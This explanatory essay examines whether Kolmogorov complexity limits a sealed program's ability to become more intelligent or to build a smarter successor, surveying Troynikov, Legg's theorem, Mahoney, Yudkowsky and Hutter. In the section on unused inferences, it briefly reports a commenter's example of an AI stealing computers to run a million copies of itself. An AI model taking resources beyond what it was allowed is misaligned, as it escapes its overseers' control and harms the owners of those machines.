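# Kolmogorov complexity and intelligence: what a program can learn by computing, and what it has to observe

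## What Kolmogorov complexity measures and what it ignores

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a text, an image file or a program's source code. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the object and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff was working on induction, Kolmogorov on information and Chaitin on randomness (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

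Kolmogorov complexity also figures in a dispute about machine intelligence. The question is whether a program that receives no input and can only compute can become more intelligent, or write a successor more intelligent than itself. The answer bears on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. A simple theorem shows that computing adds almost nothing to a program's Kolmogorov complexity. Some people conclude that a program without input can't become more intelligent or write a more intelligent successor. Others accept the theorem but think it has little to do with intelligence.

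A program can learn from stored data, computation, or observation. Stored data are records it holds but has never examined, such as a disk full of old weather readings. Computation lets it work out something that already follows from what it has, such as the trillionth digit of pi. Observation gives it new input from outside, including the results of experiments. A sealed program can still use its stored data and compute, but it can't observe.

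A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives an example of something a program can learn only by observation. If a person flips a coin and hides it, a program cannot tell whether it landed heads or tails, and it cannot build a successor that can. But the commenter also points out that an AI that has the axioms of mathematics does not immediately prove every theorem, and that no AI has watched all of YouTube. Proving the theorems takes computation. The videos count as stored data if they are already on the AI's disk, and as observations if it still has to fetch them.

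### The shortest program

A program, for this purpose, is a string of bits that runs on a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a description of it. Call the machine U, and write U(p) = x when U runs the program p, outputs x and halts. Then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The minimum ranges over all programs that halt, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to do so. The standard modern version adds one technical requirement: a program must be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell from the program's own bits where it ends. This makes programs slightly longer and lets a programmer glue them end to end without punctuation.

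A program may also get a second string, y, to work from. The conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the size in bits of the smallest such program that prints x. It measures how much more information someone who already has y needs to produce x. If y is a novel and x is the same novel in capital letters, K(x|y) is tiny, though K(x) may be a million bits. K(x|y) never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant, because the program can ignore y.

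The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows this with LISP and Java. If a compiler for Java programs is written in LISP, then the compiler followed by the shortest Java program for x is a LISP program for x. So K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most the length of the compiler, and the same argument works with the languages swapped. A compiler of a few hundred thousand bits is small compared with a string of a billion bits but far longer than a string of twenty bits, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi find little meaning in a statement that a particular string has a K of exactly so many bits.

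K can be far smaller than the length of the object. A billion digits of pi take about 3.3 billion bits to write out. But pi equals 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), and a short program can add up this series and stop after the required number of digits. The program consists of a fixed part and the number of digits to produce. One billion takes 30 bits in binary and one thousand takes 10, so going from a thousand digits to a billion adds only about 20 bits to the program.

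A sequence of a thousand fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2^1000 possible sequences and fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a million has a program that short. A program can always contain the flips and print them, which takes 1,000 bits plus a small overhead. K is therefore about 1,000 for nearly all such sequences. A few thousand flips almost always have a higher K than all the digits of pi calculated so far.

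The print program sets an upper limit on K for every string, and random noise reaches it. Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), therefore doubts that K is a useful measure of complexity. He would accept it as a measure of randomness if it could be calculated. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of very low K in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he imagines that the laws of physics fit into 500 bits. A computer with unlimited memory could then generate the whole universe, including every planet and library, from a 500-bit program, so K of the universe would be 500 bits. Earth alone would have a far higher K, because its program must also specify where in the universe to look.

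Shalizi's complaint that nobody can calculate K is a theorem. The obvious method is to try all programs in order of length until one outputs x. It fails, as Leonid Levin notes in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), because some programs never halt and no general procedure can identify them. Bédard proves that every other method fails too. Suppose a program M could compute K, and suppose M is 10,000 bits long. Write a new program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to find the K of each, and outputs the first string whose K exceeds one million. This new program contains M, a few instructions and the number one million, which takes some 41 bits in self-delimiting form. It is not much longer than 10,000 bits, and yet it outputs a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. So M cannot exist. (If M is longer, choose a larger number than a million.)

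One can approach K from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Ordinary compression software such as gzip also gives an upper bound, which Grünwald and Vitányi consider adequate for many kinds of data. For the digits of pi, the bound would be far too high, because the digits show no uneven frequencies or repeated blocks for the software to exploit.

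### What computing cannot add

The theorem at the centre of the dispute concerns what happens to K when a computation f turns an object x into a new object f(x). Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it in this form:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither x nor f. Call this the non-increase of information. The proof is a recipe for a program. Take the shortest program for x, take the shortest program for f, and put in front of them a short fixed instruction: run the program for x, then apply f to its output. Because the programs are self-delimiting, the machine knows where one stops and the other starts. The combined program outputs f(x), and its length is the sum on the right. The shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than that.

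Computing can easily destroy information but can create hardly any, however elaborate its output looks. A function that outputs zero for every input destroys all the information in that input. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner may be very intricate, but its K is at most a constant higher than that of the code that sets up the tournament, because running that code is one way to produce the winner.

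The bound does not depend on how much computation f performs. The LessWrong commenter imagines two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, that differ only in how many games of self-play they run. Changing "run 1 game" to "run 10^20 games" means writing a larger number into the source code. In binary, 10^20 has 67 digits, so K of the fully trained player exceeds K of the beginner by at most about 67 bits, or roughly eight typed characters. (The commenter gets it down to about four, since "10^20" is a shorter way to write the number.) This assumes that self-play involves no true randomness. Programs usually draw their random numbers from a deterministic generator, which satisfies the assumption if the source code includes the generator's starting value.

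Claude Shannon's information theory, which is older and deals in probabilities, has a parallel rule. There the basic quantity is entropy, the average of log(1/p) over the possible outcomes of a random variable, where p is the probability of each outcome (logarithms here are to base 2). The mutual information I(W;X) is the amount by which seeing X reduces one's uncertainty about W. Let W be the temperature outside, X a thermometer reading, and Y anything that a computer calculates from the reading alone. The data-processing inequality then says that

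I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

This is because someone who has X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together give exactly as much information about W as X alone, and Y alone cannot give more.

The inequality for K limits bits of every kind, while the inequality for I(W;X) limits only bits about W. The difference matters when the sealed program has a source of true randomness, which Yudkowsky allows as the one exception to his claim that a closed system cannot raise its K. The program can raise its K as far as its memory permits by storing random bits, but it learns nothing about the hidden coin. Levin proved that a similar limit on information applies to individual strings as well as to averages. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, no deterministic procedure can increase the information in one string about another by more than a constant. Randomised procedures can do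 so only with negligible probability, as Peter Gács explains in his *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021). For facts that only observation can supply, this limit is firmer than the limit on K, because adding randomness does not overcome it.

### Compression and prediction

Kolmogorov complexity is connected to intelligence through prediction, which is nearly the same task as compression. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The winner of each race has to be transmitted in as few bits as possible. A code that treats all the horses alike needs three bits. A better code uses one bit for the favourite, two for the next horse, then three, then four, and six for each of the outsiders, which averages two bits a race. In general, an efficient code uses about log(1/p)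 bits for an outcome of probability p, so good predictions lead to short codes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) adds the converse, that the code lengths of any valid code can be read as a set of probabilities. Developers train large language models to minimise the same quantity, log(1/p), for the next word or word fragment of a text, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at compressing it.

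If prediction is compression, then the best conceivable compressor should yield the best conceivable predictor. That is more or less the proposal of Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. Feed a universal machine a program whose bits come from coin flips. A program of length |p| turns up with probability 2^−|p|, so short programs are far likelier than long ones, and each string x gets a total probability

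P(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that output x.

For this probability, log(1/P(x)) equals K(x) up to a constant. The Solomonoff predictor discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then averages the remaining programs' predictions of what comes next, using each program's weight.

If a process in the world is computable and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor gives that program a starting weight of about 2^−1000. The probability it assigns to any sequence of data is therefore at least that weight times the probability that the true program assigns. In terms of code length, the predictor's code for the data is at most about 1,000 bits longer than that of a predictor that used the true program from the start, however long the sequence is. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the matching bound for errors: the expected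 sum of squared prediction errors is at most proportional to the K of the process.

No one can build such a predictor, because no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Even for the ideal predictor, a bad enough choice of universal machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large, a caveat that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats. Li and Teng show that an approximate predictor whose average coding loss is very close to the ideal can still fail badly on processes with a high K, because those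 processes carry so little weight in the average.

The Solomonoff predictor is also an odd case for the question about the sealed program, because it can still learn only from observation. By stipulation, it has already run every program to the end, so it has no computation left to do and no unread records. How far this applies to a real program depends on how much computation that program has left to do.

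### Running time, finding time and usefulness

K ignores running time. The series for pi above converges so slowly that a billion correct digits would require about 10^1,000,000,000 terms, more than any computer could ever add. A somewhat longer program with a better series finishes within an hour on an ordinary desktop, but only the shorter program counts for K. The two versions of AlphaZero differ by 67 bits, but only the trained version is ready to play Go well. Goldberg and colleagues accept that K is of philosophical interest but deny that it is by itself an adequate basis for a theory of learning by computers. For that purpose, they and others use versions of K with a time limit.

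K also leaves out finding time, the time it takes to discover a short program. A billion digits from the middle of pi's expansion have low K if the starting point is easy to specify, but someone who isn't told where the digits come from may never work it out. Cryptographers rely on short programs being hard to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a brief key into a long string. The string's K is hardly more than the combined length of the key and the generator, yet if standard conjectures hold, no fast test can tell the string from coin flips without the key. Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption shared by K and Shannon's entropy that whoever examines the data has unlimited computing power.

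K also does not distinguish useful bits from useless ones. A thousand bits of physical law and a thousand coin flips count the same, although the law helps predict many other things and the flips predict nothing. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a cat photograph raises K, though it leaves hardly anything in the picture to learn.

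## The view that a program cannot write a more intelligent program

The non-increase of information is a theorem about the length of programs, and it becomes a limit on intelligence only with a further premise that ties intelligence to K. Anton Troynikov supplied such a premise in a thread on Twitter, where he posts as @atroyn. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), Troynikov is an engineer and founder who has worked in robotics and computer vision. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of the thread, which comes to this:

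1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world, or predicts it more accurately, so it has a higher K than a less intelligent one.
4. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires a program p1 that writes a program p2 with K(p2) > K(p1).
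5. No program can write a program with a higher K than its own.
6. So recursive self-improvement is impossible.

Troynikov leaves the fifth step almost unspoken. He says what p1 would have to write and calls it a contradiction.

Intelligence includes acting as well as predicting, but a program that chooses actions to gain a reward has to predict which actions will bring it. A limit on prediction would therefore also limit the program's choices. The argument's steps about K are more doubtful than its focus on prediction.

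### How much complexity a program can add

The claim that no program can write a program with a higher K than its own is nearly true. Matt Mahoney, who writes data-compression software, put it first in a list of arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) that he sent to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI (Mahoney 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*). A week later, Peter de Blanc posted a counterexample on SL4, which McCabe (2008) quotes in his reply. In the counterexample, a machine builds a copy of itself and raises the copy's model number by one. It has endlessly many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines have a K no higher than the first one's, so eventually a machine in this line builds one with a higher K than its own.

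But the gain is tiny. As with AlphaZero's games of self-play, a description of the millionth machine needs only a description of the first and the number of generations, and that number takes about 30 bits in a compact code. After n generations, K has risen by roughly the logarithm of n.

Mahoney turned this into a general result, reported in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Mahoney defines a goal as a function that scores the number a program outputs. One program improves on another, roughly, if it scores higher in the same running time. A program is recursively self-improving if it writes a better program, which writes a better one still, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program in such a series grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy infers that these programs could gain very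 little knowledge in practice.

That inference is right if knowledge means bits of K. But under Mahoney's definition, scores can rise without limit while K grows slowly. Suppose the programs in a series differ only in a number n written into their code, and the nth program scores n points. The millionth program then scores a million points, and its K is about 30 bits higher than the first program's. Mahoney had written a program that met his definition, and he called it rather trivial. In a 2008 exchange with a list member named Denis, he conceded that the definition could not distinguish self-improvement from an ordinary program that would give a better answer given more time. He wanted to count only improvement that uses no outside information, which for him excluded machine learning and human education, and he asked the list how to express that formally.

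McCabe accepted both the theorem and de Blanc's exception to it, but thought neither mattered much for AI. He gave the example of a billion PCs. They can do far more work than a single PC, but their Kolmogorov complexity is close to that of one, because the description of one PC only needs the number of copies added to it.

### Better predictors that are shorter

The weakest step in Troynikov's argument is the claim that a better predictor has a higher K. A commenter under *Contra Anton* gives the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. At 20 bits a number, the hundred positions take 4,000 bits, since each has two coordinates, while the parabola's five numbers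 take 100 bits. The second program is also the better predictor, because it can calculate where the ball will be after the last measurement.

K is the length of the shortest program. If the measurements were perfect, the shortest program for the table would calculate its entries from the parabola, so the two programs would have nearly the same K. Real measurements contain small errors, and a program that stores the table has to reproduce all of them. If the last five bits of each number are noise, they add 1,000 bits to K but no information about the ball.

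The same example can be adapted to show a program doing what Troynikov calls impossible. If the first program is given a standard curve-fitting routine, it can work out the parabola from its table and write the second program without any new measurements. The second program predicts better and has a lower K than the first.

*Contra Anton* makes the point in general terms. The K of a predictor is the K of a function from observations to predictions. A poor reasoner goes wrong in a particular way for each set of observations, and its shortest program has to specify all those mistakes. Poor reasoners can therefore have almost any K, however high, while an ideal reasoner may have a short program. A program might also use several megabytes of false data in its predictions, or describe one projectile down to the atom but contain nothing about a second projectile that is about to hit the first.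 A program with only the mass, position and velocity of both projectiles would predict the collision better with far fewer bits.

Troynikov argues that a program with a lower K cannot predict as well as p1, because K(p1) is supposed to be the minimal expression of intelligence at that level. But K(p1) is the length of the shortest program that makes exactly the same predictions as p1, mistakes included. A program that makes different predictions and predicts just as well can be much shorter.

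Some commenters read him more charitably, taking p1 to be the shortest of all the programs that predict at least as well as it does. A better predictor then can't have a lower K than p1, since it would itself have been the shortest. This repairs the premise, but the premise then applies to hardly any programs. As one commenter replies, a first AI written by humans is unlikely to be the shortest at its level, and its successor may not be either. Nobody could confirm that a program was the shortest, because K is uncomputable. An AI that is longer than it needs to be can improve a great deal before K limits it. Even the shortest program at some level might make its predictions by writing and running a series of better and better programs, which most people would call self-improvement.

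Another version of the argument does not involve prediction. Let S be the source code of an AI that is more intelligent than every AI with a K below, say, a billion bits. An AI with a K well below that can rewrite itself any number of times and will never turn itself into S. It could print every possible string, including S, but it couldn't tell which one was S.

This argument is valid if S exists, but for many measures of intelligence S doesn't exist. Suppose intelligence is the score on some test that a computer can run within a time limit. Consider a program that gives the test to every string of up to two billion bits and prints the code of the best. This search program consists of the test, two numbers and a few instructions. The winner's K can't be much higher than the search program's, even if the winner is two billion bits long and very intelligent. So no program up to that length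 scores higher than every low-K program on the test. The search would take absurdly long, but K doesn't depend on running time. S can exist only if no program can calculate the measure of intelligence. Such measures exist, and one of them provides the best support for Troynikov's view.

### Legg's theorem

A commenter who faults Troynikov for ignoring running time adds that his argument may be onto something, and points to a theorem by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the first bits of a sequence and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, so that from some point on every guess is right. Legg is generous to the predictors and allows them unlimited time, memory and data. The K of an endless sequence is the length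 of the shortest program that prints it bit by bit. The theorem is this:

if p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant. A predictor that learns every sequence with a K of up to a million bits must itself have a K of about a million bits.

Like Putnam's argument against a universal computable predictor, the proof uses a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess. Legg adds a bound on the length of the shortest program that generates this sequence. Such a program needs only p and a few more instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. If p learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, because p always guesses it wrong. K(p) therefore can't be much below n.

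Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact by constructing a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor contains the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After receiving k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first k bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Early on, some of these h programs may later stop printing, but once k is large enough, all of them print forever. The predictor needs h to determine how long to wait, because a program that has stopped printing may have stopped for good or may only be slow.

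Nearly all of this predictor's length is the number h, which takes up to n + 1 bits. No short program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor could calculate h instead of containing it and would shrink to about log n bits, which the theorem rules out. This kind of predictive ability therefore takes a longer program, and a short program can't compute the extra bits, which is what Troynikov's argument requires.

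Legg also shows that such predictors are hard to find. Beyond some value of n, which Legg puts in the order of 1,000, a consistent formal system such as a standard set of axioms for mathematics can't prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the predictor and print it. The predictor's K would then be about log n, when it has to be about n. Legg concludes that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

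Troynikov's defenders can use the theorem to answer the main counterexample in *Contra Anton*. The post presents the ideal Bayesian reasoner as a short program that beats longer ones, and mentions only in passing that it would need some approximation scheme to be computable. The Solomonoff predictor is short to describe and learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg's bound applies to every predictor that a computer can run, so no short program of that kind learns every sequence up to a high K.

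Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, is more hopeful about Solomonoff's method. He sees no barrier to ever better approximations of it, and so no fixed level at which learning machines must stop improving. Legg's theorem is compatible with that, but it implies that a predictor needs about one more bit for each one-bit increase in the K up to which it learns every sequence.

### What the theorem leaves open

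Legg's bound applies to a predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain K. It doesn't stop a short predictor from learning some sequences far more complex than itself. Legg gives the example of a predictor that always guesses 0. It learns any sequence that starts with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever, although the K of that sequence is about a million bits. A slightly longer predictor can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and random the block is.

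The sequences that do require a long predictor are very slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth bit within 2^n steps. That limit is about 10^30 steps for the hundredth bit and about 10^90 for the three-hundredth, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Given n bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit with the first one, in a fixed order, that fits the data. Legg adds that a limit that grows even faster, such as 2^(2^n), would also work.

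So if the processes that generate an AI's data stay within that limit, one short program can eventually learn them all, and no successor needs a higher K to learn them. To use Legg's theorem against self-improvement, a defender of Troynikov would have to show that the world contains sequences beyond the limit and that an AI needs to predict them.

A defender might answer that the short predictor is hopelessly slow, and that real predictors have to be fast. A version of the bound does hold if the predictor has a time limit. Legg points out that his proof also works for complexity measures that count time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. If a predictor takes one second per guess, the sequence that defeats it takes about one second per bit to generate. Such a sequence could easily occur. In a game of matching pennies, for example, an opponent with a copy of the program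 could run it before each move and do the opposite. But few things in nature contain a copy of the program that predicts them, so a predictor that loses every round of this game can still get better at forecasting the weather.

### The halting problem

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky discusses a related argument about the halting problem, the task of telling which programs eventually halt. No program can do this for all programs, but a given solver may do it for every program up to a certain size. That size can exceed the solver's own K by at most a constant, because one can write a slightly longer program that uses the solver to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. According to the argument, a program must raise its K to solve the problem for larger programs, and a sealed program can't do that, so it needs input from its senses to become more capable.

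Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. A high K is necessary but not sufficient for solving the halting problem for programs up to a large size. Adding random bits to a program would raise its K without adding any mathematical knowledge.

Actual solvers may also never come close to the bound. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer whose size can be measured by its number of internal states. According to the argument, a machine with 500 states might solve the halting problem for all machines of up to about 500 states. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a 500-state machine solved it for all machines of up to 50. A solver far below its limit can improve without any increase in its Kolmogorov complexity.

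Observation would not supply the missing information either. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the correct answers to halting questions. A program would have no way to check the answers, so it could benefit from them only if its makers had built it to trust the light. In a universe that a computer could simulate, no light gives correct answers to all such questions. Likewise, a program that received Legg's number h from outside could not confirm that it was correct. The bits that a program provably can't compute here are therefore quite different from the result of a coin flip, which anyone can learn by looking.

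### Evolution and the remaining limits

One commenter under *Contra Anton* asks whether Troynikov's argument would also rule out evolution and learning in children. A defender can fairly reply that children can learn through their senses what they don't inherit, without violating the non-increase of information. Mahoney estimates that humans have about 10^7 bits of genetic information and can learn about 10^9 bits. Natural evolution isn't a closed system either, since it has random mutations and an environment that selects among them.

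Simulated evolution in a sealed computer is a harder case for defenders of this view. The first organisms do badly, but their descendants do well without any information entering from outside. A defender can reply that the successful organisms were already implicit in the simulation's code, which is true as far as Kolmogorov complexity is concerned. But nothing prevents an AI from containing such a simulation and using it to breed its own successors.

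Hall uses evolution to argue against another form of pessimism, which AI researchers call the bootstrap fallacy. They had seen self-improving programs, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, start well and then stall, and some concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a mistaken idea. Hall replies that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds science the most persuasive example. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community. The failures he discusses date from the first fifty years of AI and are poor evidence about later programs.

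Yampolskiy lists many other obstacles, most of which have little to do with K. Some are upper limits, such as the physical limits on how much a computer can calculate. Similarly, no program can improve on perfect play in checkers, which researchers have solved. But a program may be far below these limits.

Testing a successor presents other obstacles. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and Yampolskiy takes high intelligence to be such a property. He acknowledges that the theorem has less force for programs designed for a purpose. The theorem also doesn't rule out running a program for a limited time and recording its score. Choosing the test is harder, because if one version of an AI is better at chess and another at poker, it isn't obvious which is more intelligent. Yampolskiy also considers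 how a system could test for intelligence above its own level to be an unsolved problem.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system can't prove its own soundness, so an AI that reasons within such a system can't prove that everything a successor derives from the same axioms will be true. This is a problem for an AI that requires a proof before it changes anything, but one that accepts good test results, as human programmers usually do, can go ahead at the risk of mistakes. Yampolskiy worries about such mistakes too, because small, initially harmless errors could accumulate over many generations until the system fails.

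He also offers a proof by contradiction that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program R can't solve a problem. If R rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then the rewriting was part of R's solution, and R could solve the problem after all. Mahoney's list includes the same idea, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yudkowsky compares it to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The proof works only if R counts as able to solve everything its successors will ever solve, however long they take. Under a time limit, R may fail to solve a problem that its successor solves, without contradiction.

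## The view that running time makes the difference

Troynikov credits a program with everything it would eventually produce, however long that takes. The LessWrong commenter who compared two versions of AlphaZero considers this a central flaw. The two versions have almost the same K, but only the one that has finished its 10^20 games can play Go well now. The other would need about three million years to catch up, even at a million games a second.

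The commenter makes the same point with two AIs. Suppose AI_1 builds AI_2, which then does something impressive, such as designing a drug. In a sense AI_1 designed the drug, by building AI_2. K is consistent with this description, because anyone with AI_1's code can get the drug's formula by running the code and waiting, so the formula's K is hardly higher than AI_1's. But AI_2 exists and does the work, and the commenter finds it odd to leave it out of the description.

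Another commenter under *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* restates Troynikov's argument without mentioning K. The commenter argues that a machine can only build machines it could simulate, so it might as well simulate them instead of building them. That would be right if the machine had unlimited time and memory. But if AI_1 needs a thousand steps to simulate one step of AI_2, it needs nearly three years to simulate a day of AI_2's work.

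A third commenter considers a program that finds a faster program and proves that both make the same inferences. If K measures the function from observations to predictions, as *Contra Anton* proposes, the two programs have exactly the same K. Most people would still call the change self-improvement.

### Unused inferences, data and plans

The first commenter names three things an AI could still do without violating the non-increase of information. It could draw new inferences from what it already knows, such as by proving theorems it hasn't yet proved. It could process available data that it hasn't seen, such as the videos on YouTube. And it could carry out plans that it is already able to carry out but hasn't. An early human-level AI is unlikely to be doing every remote job in the world while also starting many ambitious projects of its own. A successor that did more of any of these things,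 or did them faster, would be an improvement.

A sealed program can make full use of only the first reserve. It can read the data on its own disk but can't download more, and it can carry out few plans that require acting on the world. The commenter was writing about AIs in general, most of which aren't sealed, and all three reserves count for those. For a sealed program, the argument depends on how much it could still infer.

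The commenter's simplest example of self-improvement is an AI that rewrites its low-level code to run faster. A more contentious example is an AI that buys or steals computers and runs a million copies of itself, which then collaborate. The commenter would count this too, since one AI system has created a more powerful one, even though the new system consists of copies of the old. Like McCabe's billion PCs, the million copies have a K only slightly higher than that of a single copy.

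The AI theorist Marcus Hutter is less sure about copies. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of software minds whose supply of computing power keeps growing. If the society spends all the extra power on new members, no member gets more computing power, so each one's intelligence stays bounded even if its algorithms improve. The society would produce more inventions per year, but it is harder to say whether it would also become more intelligent. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

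How much copies help depends on the task. A million copies can check a million candidate proofs in the time one copy takes to check one. They can't speed up a calculation in which every step requires the result of the previous step, but faster code speeds up both kinds of task.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives a much larger example of what computing alone might achieve. Someone writes a 400-bit program and runs it on a computer with unlimited memory. The program contains the laws of a simulated universe far bigger than the one astronomers can see. Life evolves on one of its planets, becomes intelligent, develops science, builds computers and spreads through space. After an immense time, a network of superhuman minds spans the whole universe. The program then displays a problem across the sky, with a warning that the universe will be destroyed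 if the answer is wrong.

Nothing has entered this universe since the program started, so its K can't have risen by more than the few bits needed to specify how long the program has run. By this measure the civilisation contains about 400 bits, including everything it has learned from theory and experiment. The programmer has a far higher K, because singling out one human brain from all the possible ones takes far more than 400 bits. A single mind within the civilisation may also have a far higher K than the whole, just as Earth has a higher K than the universe. Yudkowsky asks whether that mind would be more powerful than the civilisation it belongs to. It clearly would not, so K is a poor guide to power here.

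Yudkowsky traces the civilisation's mathematical ability back step by step. Its members adopted each mathematical belief after some event, such as the output of a calculator or a thought in someone's brain, using rules they already had for what to conclude from such events. They may have improved those rules, but only by using earlier ones. The first intelligent beings noticed, for example, that the standard axioms of arithmetic had never produced a contradiction, and inferred that they probably never would. The ability to make such inferences came from natural selection, which keeps what works, and natural selection followed from the 400 bits of physics. Yudkowsky thinks human mathematics has the same kind of origin, in a universe that appears to be just as sealed.

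The example assumes that such a short program exists. Yudkowsky believes that even shorter ones do, and bets that a Turing machine with about 15 states could produce a civilisation of this size and then halt. Nobody has found one. The best evidence is our own universe, which produced mathematicians, but no one knows how long its complete laws are or whether they include true randomness.

Even this civilisation would face the limits on the halting problem. An outsider could send it another 400-bit program and ask whether it ever halts. That program might itself unfold into an equally large civilisation, and the first civilisation might have no way to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky puts the limit in terms of the Busy Beaver numbers. In one common version, BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting. Anyone who knew BB(100) could decide whether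 any 100-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would run forever. Yudkowsky doubts that humanity's descendants would ever agree on a value much beyond BB(20), even with infinite space and time. He thinks they would certainly not reach BB(100), because a machine with fewer than 100 states could contain a civilisation as powerful as theirs. He accepts the same limit for a self-improving mind without senses, though it leaves such a mind enormous room for improvement.

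Yudkowsky also argues that looking at the world would hardly help with mathematics. Even if a brilliant proof appeared in the sky, a sealed program with unlimited memory could already have found it by listing every possible sensory experience up to a given length, along with its own reaction to each. This argument depends on unlimited computing power. A one-page proof takes about 10,000 bits, and no physical computer could go through 2^10,000 possible pages. For a program with a time limit, a page written by someone else can be very useful, even though everything on it follows from axioms the program already has. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a mind running on a laptop might be more limited in practice than his argument suggests.

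### Measures of intelligence with and without a clock

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence ignores running time. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from definitions by psychologists and condense them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn the sentence into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

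Υ(π) = the sum of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ.

An environment is any computable process that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. It may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and the definition includes only environments where the total can't exceed 1. The factor 2^−K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight, so one with a K of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one with a K of 20 bits. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others.

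This formula uses the K of the environments, not the agent's own K, so it does not support Troynikov's premise that a more intelligent program has a higher K. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, combines the Solomonoff predictor with a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Like that predictor, AIXI is uncomputable.

Computing time doesn't affect the score either. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can compute for as long as it needs before each move. A program that simulated 10^20 games of Go before its first move would score as well at Go as one that had already finished its training. An agent does score higher if it learns from fewer observations, but the definition measures that speed in turns rather than seconds.

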